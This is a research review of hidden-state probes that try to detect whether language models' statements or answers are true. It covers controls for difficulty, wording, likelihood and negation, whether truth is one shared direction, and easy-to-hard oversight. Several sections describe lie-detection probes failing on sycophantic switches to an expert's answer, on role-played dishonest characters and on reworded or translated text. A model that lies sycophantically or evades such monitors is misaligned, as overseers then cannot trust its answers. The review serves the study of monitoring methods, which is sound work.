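A probe that reads a complete solution can detect more than the question, but much of what it detects may also be visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares such probes with a text-based classifier on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in reasoning mode. The classifier uses eleven features of the reasoning trace, such as how often the model checks or abandons its work, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are.

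Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. The probe scored 0.81 for both models, and the text baseline scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so the probe fell short of the margin both times. The differences were larger than chance would explain, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states did add something, but much less than the gap between 0.81 and chance (0.5) suggests. The researchers also kept all solutions to a problem in either the training or the test data, so the probe was never tested on a problem it had been trained on.

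They then examined which wrong answers the probe caught. From many points in each wrong trace, they had the model write several new continuations and counted how many ended in the right answer. They used these counts to separate the wrong answers into problems the model could hardly ever solve, solutions ruined by one step, and near misses, where the model could still reach the right answer throughout. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 81% of the ruined solutions and 47% of the near misses as more likely right than wrong. It made this mistake on problems beyond the model's ability about as often as on ruined solutions.

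A pure difficulty detector should do best on the problems that the model can't solve, so difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern. The probe may be detecting hesitation. A model may hesitate when it is close to a right answer but give a confident wrong answer when it can't solve the problem. This would be a serious weakness on hard questions, where confident errors matter most. The hidden states may still contain the information needed for a better ranking. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe partly on the results of the new continuations, and it reversed the order of ruined solutions and near misses. That probe also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause.

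### Likely text and true text

Probes for statement truth avoid the difficulty problem when researchers choose the statements, but they may detect how likely the wording is instead of whether the statement is true. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark built a data set of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims, each ending with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. They trained probes to tell the two groups apart and applied these probes to true and false statements.

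The likelihood probes worked on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text is 0.95. They did worse than chance on other data sets, especially those where the correlation is negative. The correlation is −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words, for the same reason as with negated statements about cities. The truth probes generalised much better overall, so they must have detected something besides likelihood.

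The same control was less reassuring when Marks and Tegmark used it to change the model's output. On false statements about Spanish words, the difference-in-means direction for likely text moved LLaMA-2-13B 0.70 of the way to treating them like true ones, close to the 0.77 for the direction from statements about cities. They suggest this happened because truth and likelihood almost coincide on these statements. A direction's effect on the model's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that it represents truth, unless the test statements separate truth from likelihood.

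Marks and Tegmark also point out that their statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Negation, typos and translation

Marks and Tegmark recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on statements containing "not". Poulis and colleagues' probes failed in the same way in early layers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the cause was the probe or the model's representation. They changed the wording of statements and trained a new probe on the changed versions, so a low score would suggest that the representation was the cause.

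On negated statements, the retrained probe did as well as before. Haller and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still represented whether these statements were true, and that the original probe had learned the wrong feature. Adding negated sentences to the training set, as Marks and Tegmark did, can therefore fix this kind of failure.

Other changes did more damage. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity:

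perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token))

*N* is the number of tokens, and *P* is the probability the model gives each token based on the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. On simple true-or-false statements, every probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Translation was an exception because it barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than the other changes did.

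The same trend appeared in ten models from four families and on four data sets, although its strength varied a lot. Gemma-3 4B was nearly unaffected, with a slope of −0.07 for AUROC against perplexity. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the largest model, was the most affected, with a slope of −1.53. Probes had higher AUROCs on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly than on the full set, but their AUROCs fell at about the same rate when the wording changed. So even if a model answers the standard version of a question correctly, a probe may fail on an awkwardly worded version.

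Haller and colleagues take the results as evidence that models represent truth only for text resembling their training data. But the changes may also have removed information. A typo in the name of a small town can make the town unrecognisable to a person too, and machine translation can alter a statement's meaning while its label stays the same. Some of the drop would then come from statements that no probe could classify. The results still matter for easy-to-hard tests, because unfamiliar terms may be part of what makes a question hard.

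### False statements that sound right

The false statements in many data sets are also too easy to recognise. Azaria and Mitchell made most of theirs by replacing part of a true statement with a random alternative, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that a language model would rarely make such mistakes, and give the example of a statement that zebras fly. A probe could separate these statements from true ones by detecting absurdity, and then fail on the plausible errors that models make.

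Before building new data, Servedio and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 20 probes for each of five layers. The results matched closely, with the best layer of Llama 2 7B averaging 82.8% accuracy on topics absent from training, compared with 83.0% in the original. The first study's results are therefore reproducible, and the criticism concerns what the statements measure.

They then replaced the random errors with plausible ones. For each true statement, they listed alternatives that could fill the same place, computed the model's perplexity on each resulting sentence, and picked false versions, favoring those with low perplexity. They dropped a fact if the true version did not rank among the most likely candidates, on the assumption that the model hadn't learned it. Each model gets its own data set because the same false sentence can have low perplexity for one model and high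 perplexity for another. A second data set consists of the models' own answers to questions.

They conclude that the earlier findings hold only in part and that probes still generalise poorly to text written by a model. They also repeated another of Azaria and Mitchell's tests, in which probes trained on the template statements judged 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.77 but the accuracy was only 64%. Raising the cut-off to about 0.89 increased the accuracy to 73%, so part of the poor generalisation came from the probes calling too many of the model's sentences true.

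Dropping facts that the model probably doesn't know makes for a fairer test of the probe, but it also removes some of the hardest questions. A high score on the remaining statements would show that the probe can detect plausible falsehoods when the model knows the truth, but the overseer doesn't know in advance which questions the model can answer.

### How far wording alone can go

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with that of a simple classifier that uses only wording. The classifier is trained on counts of short sequences of letters and words in each statement, and has no language model to supply knowledge. Garg then calculates a ratio, *U*, in the same way as PGR, but with this classifier's score as the floor and the best possible score as the ceiling.

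Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's published accuracies, with the ceiling set to 1:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 | up to 0.98 |
| Number comparisons | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The wording classifier was no better than guessing on either transfer, so the probes can't have relied on particular words or spellings shared by the two data sets. Within a single data set, though, wording can be enough. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of statement. The words for the numbers often show which is larger, since a number in the nineties is larger than nearly all the others. A probe with an accuracy of 0.99 on those statements would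 therefore provide almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

Garg's result is strong evidence against the claim that truth probes only learn wording, but it doesn't rule out that they learn plausibility. Counting words can't reveal that a flying zebra is absurd, while a large language model's hidden states can. Marks and Tegmark's likelihood control helps address this possibility. Among the negated Spanish statements, the false ones tend to be the more probable text, so a likelihood probe would tend to rank false statements above true ones. The truth probes reached 0.96 or more on these statements, so neither wording nor likelihood explains the transfer. Common belief is still a possible explanation, and all of these statements are easy, so the result doesn't show how the probes would do on hard ones.

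By the same formula, the probe in Subhnil and colleagues' study achieved about 14% of the possible improvement over their text baseline in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one. A probe on written solutions can have an AUROC above 0.8 and still add little to what a reader could work out from the text.

### Controls for an easy-to-hard test

Each shortcut calls for a different control, and a probe can pass one and fail another.

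| What the probe may detect | Control |
|---|---|
| How hard the question is for the model | Collect many answers to each question and compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The topic or wording of the question | Predict correctness from the question text, and from the hidden state before the answer begins |
| The wording of the statement or solution | Train a text-only classifier on the same easy data and test it on the same hard data |
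| Text that is likely | Include negated statements and others where truth and likelihood disagree |
| Absurd errors | Use false answers that the model being tested finds plausible |
| The instructions in the prompt | Score true and false answers under the same prompt |
| Questions seen in training | Put all answers to a question in either the training data or the test data |

The control for instructions matters when researchers tell a model to play a character with false beliefs, because a probe could then detect the character's prompt rather than whether the answer is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers by three models playing such characters. Many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came with the same character prompt. The successful probe on Gemma models shows that this failure isn't inevitable. The paper recommends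 training data in which truth varies independently of other features a probe might pick up.

The text-only classifier, like the probe, has to train on the easy questions. A classifier trained on the hard questions would measure how much the wording reveals to someone who has labels for them, and an overseer doesn't have those labels. A second probe trained on the hard questions is still useful as a ceiling. Researchers should also set the required margin over the baselines before they see the results, as Subhnil and colleagues did, so that they can't describe a small gain as success afterward.

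Right and wrong answers to the same question are hardest to compare on hard questions, where the comparison matters most. A question is usable only if the model sometimes answers it correctly and sometimes incorrectly. In the set of 128 MATH problems, only 22 had enough answers of both kinds. If the model always gets a question wrong, there is no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. Researchers can write the missing answers themselves, but these may differ in style from the model's own, and a probe could separate them by style alone. Researchers would need the text-only baseline again to check for this.

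## Whether models hold one representation of truth

A probe that passes these controls detects something other than difficulty or wording, but its direction may still work only for the kind of question it was trained on. Hase and colleagues, however, suggested that easy examples might encourage a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which should not vary with the subject or difficulty of the question. They were trying to explain why ten easy examples improved Llama-2-70b's answers to hard questions, and thought so few examples were more likely to have drawn out knowledge the model already had than to have taught it new skills.

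Hase and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who deliberately used statements so simple that their models were very likely to understand them, so that work provides no evidence about difficulty. Examples in a prompt can also help just by showing the model that the text is a quiz.

If a model represents truth along one direction for all questions, easy questions are enough to find it, and a probe that fails on hard questions was trained on the wrong layer or on too narrow a set of questions. If the model instead uses a different direction for each kind of question, a probe trained on easy questions works only on hard questions of the same kind.

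### Evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark found that whether a model holds one representation of truth depends on its size. In LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, possibly including truth. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words, regardless of fitting method.

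Their intervention experiments test whether a direction from one topic also affects the model's verdicts on another. They added difference-in-means directions to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted them from those of true ones. The table gives the full results for these directions, and an effect of 1 again means a complete switch to the opposite verdict.

| Direction from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
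|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted to number comparisons could make LLaMA-2-70B reject true Spanish translations as firmly as false ones, though the two topics have almost nothing in common. This is the study's best evidence that the model uses one direction for several topics. The direction for text likelihood was about as good as the truth directions at making the model accept false statements, but much worse at making it reject true ones (an effect of 0.27, against 0.89 to 1.03). Text likelihood can therefore explain only part of the effect.

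In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced its effect on the model's verdicts from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on statements containing "not". They collected true and false statements on six topics, paired each with a negated version, and modelled the hidden state *a* at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as

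*a* ≈ *μ* + *τg* + *τpq*

Here *μ* is the average hidden state for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is the stable truth direction and *q* is the one that flips with "not", the two directions that Poulis and colleagues later measured at different layers. The formula gives four cases:

| Statement | *τ* | *p* | *a* − *μ* |
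|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | *g* + *q* |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −*g* − *q* |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | *g* − *q* |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −*g* + *q* |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the two plain statements learns the direction *g* + *q*. It gives a true negated statement the score (*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|². If *g* and *q* are equally long, the score is 0 and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If *q* is longer, the score is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, as the probes of Poulis and colleagues did in early layers. Training on all four statements fixes this, because *q* cancels out of both averages and leaves the direction *g*.

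Bürger and colleagues tested the formula by learning *g* from five topics and applying it to the sixth. The AUROC was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. Including German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not add a third important direction. Together, *g* and *q* accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the average hidden states of true and false statements, but only about 10% in the raw hidden states, where most variation is unrelated to truth.

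Some directions also appear to be specific to one topic. When Bürger and colleagues removed *g* and *q* from the hidden states and trained a new probe on statements about cities, it still separated true from false for cities but failed on other topics. They conclude that some features correlate with truth only within a single topic, and recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic so that these features cancel out.

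They also tested whether probes trained on these simple statements could detect lies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played roles in 26 scenarios, such as an estate agent whose house has a hidden termite problem, each with and without an incentive to lie. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand and kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. A classifier based on *g*, with a cut-off adjusted for negation, was 93.8% accurate. Difference-in-means reached 90.5% and logistic regression 79%, although logistic regression had been slightly better than both on statements about new topics. In the termite scenario, unlike with hard questions, the prompt states the fact that the agent conceals, so the probe may only need to detect that the reply contradicts the prompt.

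### One probe for many kinds of task

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested more than short factual statements in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and found that the choice of training data mattered much more than it had for those statements. They first trained a logistic regression probe on hidden states from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer falsely. The probe was 82% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other data sets, where guessing gives 50%.

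They then trained probes on 41 data sets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on three other kinds: sentence completion, short factual answers and summaries. Each data set contained correct and incorrect answers, and GPT-4 wrote some of the incorrect ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the new tasks.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | LLaMA-2-13B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
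| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| Difference-in-means probe | 70.5% | 73.9% | 77.1% |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each data set worked about as well as 800. Adding examples of the test tasks to the training data raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B-chat from 69.2% to 79.1%, so training on many other tasks doesn't fully replace training on the test tasks.

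Liu and colleagues interpret their results as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, the boundary between true and false that a single linear probe draws. However, their probe joins the outputs of several attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, rather than reading one hidden state. The researchers picked the one or two heads that worked best for each data set, assuming that different heads may contain information about different data sets. A single probe that adds up many such heads could therefore succeed even if the tasks share no single representation of truth. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether changing the hidden states along the probe's direction affects what the model writes.

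### Different directions for different tasks

The evidence against a shared direction comes mostly from probes for answer correctness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer questions from seven data sets. They trained a logistic regression probe on each data set to predict which answers were right. Probes for three sets of general factual questions worked on one another's data, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer. According to Azizian and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* had already reported that probes trained on any one of a wide range of question sets fail to generalise to the others.

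Azizian and colleagues compared the probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most pairs it was below 0.5. The closest pair, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was above 0.7, and those two probes also transferred well. Across all pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well one probe did on the other's task. The team also trained probes that could use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used.

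*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities in five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compares directions for correct answers on ARC, the biology questions in MMLU, and TruthfulQA. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B all the cosines were between −0.10 and 0.10. These directions are nearly perpendicular but may still be related. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and 0.10 is several times that.

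To test whether training on more tasks would solve the problem, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six data sets and tested it on the seventh. Whichever data set they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that data set. A more complex probe made of 16 small networks did no better. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best possible combination of the other six directions, but this also did worse than a probe trained directly on that task. So at least part of each task's direction was missing from the other six.

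This kind of failure is a serious problem when an overseer needs a cut-off. Azizian and colleagues wanted the six-task probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on the seventh task. With the default cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

Two differences in method may explain some of the disagreement with Bürger and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, so their probes may have learned to recognize which questions are difficult in each task, and the signs of difficulty probably differ between biology and arithmetic. They also probed the last layer and a layer three quarters of the way through the model, whereas Bürger and colleagues probed a layer less than halfway through.

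### General and specific directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. On their account, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture. Hase, whose earlier paper contains the conjecture about difficulty, is a co-author.

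They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five types of true and false claim:

| Type | Example of a true claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is or isn't wrong |

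Probes trained on any one type of claim worked well on the others, with an AUROC of 0.99 when trained on definitional claims and tested on empirical ones. But they were close to chance (about 0.55) on two new data sets of lies. A probe trained on every domain at once, including both sets of lies, did about as well on each as a probe trained on that domain alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes missed it.

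Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the single-task probes. They drew the opposite conclusion, because adding up the weights of the seven single-task probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. They take this as evidence that the seven directions are perpendicular and don't interfere with one another.

An invented example shows why a probe's success on all its training tasks can't show whether a model holds one representation of truth. Suppose one model stores truth as a separate number for each task, which is zero in the other tasks. A second model stores truth as one number for all tasks, but each task also has its own cue, which always matches truth in that task and is random elsewhere. All the numbers that carry information are 1 or −1. The table gives the accuracy of a difference-in-means probe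 on each model.

| Training and test | Separate truth for each task | Shared truth plus a cue for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one task, test on another | 50% | 75% |
| Train on three tasks, test on the same three | 100% | 100% |
| Train on three tasks, test on a fourth | 50% | 94% |

In the second model, training on three tasks gives the shared number three times the weight of each cue, so the probe performs at chance only when all three cues point the wrong way. With more tasks the cues matter even less, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of tasks but barely with the number of examples.

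Only testing a probe on a task left out of its training can distinguish the two models. In such tests, Bürger and colleagues' probes were about 94% accurate on new topics, Liu and colleagues' were about 70% accurate on new kinds of task, and Azizian and colleagues' did much worse than probes trained on the new task. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains in its training data. Its success shows that one direction can classify examples from all of those domains, but not that it would work on a new one. They warn that even a very broadly trained probe may miss a new type of deception.

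### When two directions count as the same

Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity makes truth directions look less alike than they are. Hidden states vary little in most dimensions, and in their data fewer than 100 of the 8,192 contained most of the variation. Two probes can have very different weights in the other dimensions, which lowers their cosine similarity but barely affects their scores.

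They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives each direction more weight the more the test data vary along it. If *u* and *v* are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · Σ*v*) / √((*u* · Σ*u*)(*v* · Σ*v*))

Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10, which is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), which is 0.83, because both probes depend mostly on the first number.

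The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in probes' AUROC on other domains (*R*² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, its *R*² was always above 0.95, while that of the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.01. A low ordinary cosine, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, is therefore weak evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions.

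The close fit is less surprising because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This follows from each score being a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, its scores closely track the correct labels, so a second probe whose scores correlate with them will have a high AUROC. The measure helps explain a transfer result after the fact, but an overseer can't use it to predict how a probe will do on hard questions, because it requires a probe trained on labelled hard questions.

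Azizian and colleagues' strongest result is that their probes lost accuracy on tasks absent from training. This result does not depend on cosine similarity or any other similarity measure.

### Lies that the probes missed

For the first of their two sets of lies, Ying and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answer science and maths questions from MMLU twice. The second time, the prompt included a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on ordinary true and false claims had an AUROC of at most about 0.6 on these cases.

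It is unclear whether these answers are lies. The model changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, mostly ones where it had been less confident. A model that is unsure may be right to defer to a Stanford physics professor, in which case it no longer represents the new answer as false and the probe has no lie to detect. Ying and colleagues got the same results when they kept only questions on which the model had been more than 50% confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. This partly addresses the problem, but neither filter shows that the model still represented its first answer as true after reading the biography.

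In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers labelled true statements as lies, since the user expected false ones. These labels reverse literal truth, so a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0. The AUROC was about 0.55, which suggests that the instruction changed what the probes detected. Probes trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary claims, so they tended to rank true claims below false ones.

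The joint probe did well on both ordinary claims and this set, so its direction can't represent literal truth. In the notation of Bürger and colleagues, it has to behave like *q*, which flips with the context, rather than *g*. It might instead detect whether the model's output is what the situation calls for. Such a probe would help detect some kinds of dishonesty, but it might miss honest mistakes on hard questions.

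Fine-tuning after pretraining seems to make sycophantic answers harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on ordinary claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in two Qwen models, but only when they penalised large probe weights more strongly. They suggest that this pattern may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not show that the change in the hidden states causes the behaviour.

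### Erasing and adding directions

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every hidden state, and trained again on what was left. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these general directions, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

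They also removed the information about one type of truth and retrained probes on the other types. The new probes still transferred to some domains but not others, which suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not all. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains were the most important.

The directions that work in only one domain are weaker evidence that models represent several kinds of truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the claims and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features. For example, a pattern in how it writes false claims about fiction would give a probe a direction that works only on fiction.

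They also tested how the directions affect the model's answers by adjusting one layer of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05.

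Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects with directions taken from another topic, but they changed the model's verdict on a statement it had just read, while Ying and colleagues changed which answer to a question the model preferred. Ying and colleagues' general direction was also fitted partly to sycophantic answers, and their direction for sycophancy alone reduced the difference even more. One explanation they suggest is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, in which case it would be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for changing the model's answers.

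### Why a truth signal would form at all

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth separately. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason, using a toy transformer with one layer. In the model's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so a model that can tell whether the first statement is true can predict the next one better. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true from false statements along a direction.

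Suppose, for example, that half of all documents name the right country for every city, and the other half pick one of 100 countries at random each time. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds gives the right country a probability of about 0.5. A model that detects whether the first sentence is true can spread its probability evenly over all the countries if the sentence is false, and give the right country a probability close to 1 if it is true. In either case, the second model gives the country that actually follows about twice the probability that the first model does.

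A signal that forms in this way should apply to many topics, because an unreliable document is likely to be wrong about more than one. But Ying and colleagues point out that the theory leaves open whether one truth direction would work for several kinds of fact. The signal also depends on what the model has memorised. It would mark a statement as false if the statement contradicted what most of the training text says, so it would mark a common misconception as true. There would be no signal for a fact too obscure for the model to have memorised.

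### What a successful transfer can mean

A probe's success on a new topic has several possible explanations. The model may represent truth along one direction, or the probe may be detecting what the model is about to say or what people generally believe. These explanations are hard to tell apart on easy statements, where the truth, the model's answer and common belief usually agree.

False outputs can show whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues are the clearest test, and the probes mostly continued to follow the truth there. Sycophantic answers are less informative. A probe that followed the model's output would have an AUROC near 0.5 on them, but so would a probe for truth if the expert had changed what the model represents as true.

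Ying and colleagues' probes, trained on facts about the world, also classified fictional claims such as "Frodo carried a ring" as true. The direction that factual and fictional claims share may therefore represent whether an informed reader would accept a sentence in its usual context. Separating truth from common belief requires statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right. A researcher could train a probe on plain facts and apply it to TruthfulQA. If the probe ranked popular misconceptions above correct answers that the model knows, it would be following belief. If the model didn't know the correct answers, a probe for truth would make the same mistakes.

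### How to find a direction that a probe missed

Failure to transfer is just as ambiguous. In the invented example, a probe trained on one task was only 75% accurate on another, although the model stored truth in the same place for both. Training a probe on the new task can show whether the hidden states contain the information at all, as it did for counting and arithmetic. Training a probe on several other tasks shows whether data from those tasks is enough to find it.

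None of the studies above varies only the difficulty of the questions, so they leave Hase and colleagues' conjecture largely untested. Erasing a direction would test it more directly. When Roger removed the difference-in-means direction, linear probes fell to chance. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark cite, implies that removing any other single direction can't do this. A researcher could therefore compute the difference-in-means direction from easy questions, remove it from the hidden states of hard questions on the same subject, and train a new probe on what remains, using correct labels.

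If a probe trained on the hard questions after the easy direction is removed performs at chance, and one trained before the removal did better, truth has the same difference-in-means direction on the easy and hard questions. If the new probe does nearly as well as the earlier one, most of the information about truth on hard questions lies outside the easy direction. The test doesn't depend on which end of the direction means "true", so a direction for popular belief would also pass on a set of hard questions where the popular answer is always wrong. The researcher would therefore also have to check that the easy direction ranks true hard statements above false ones.
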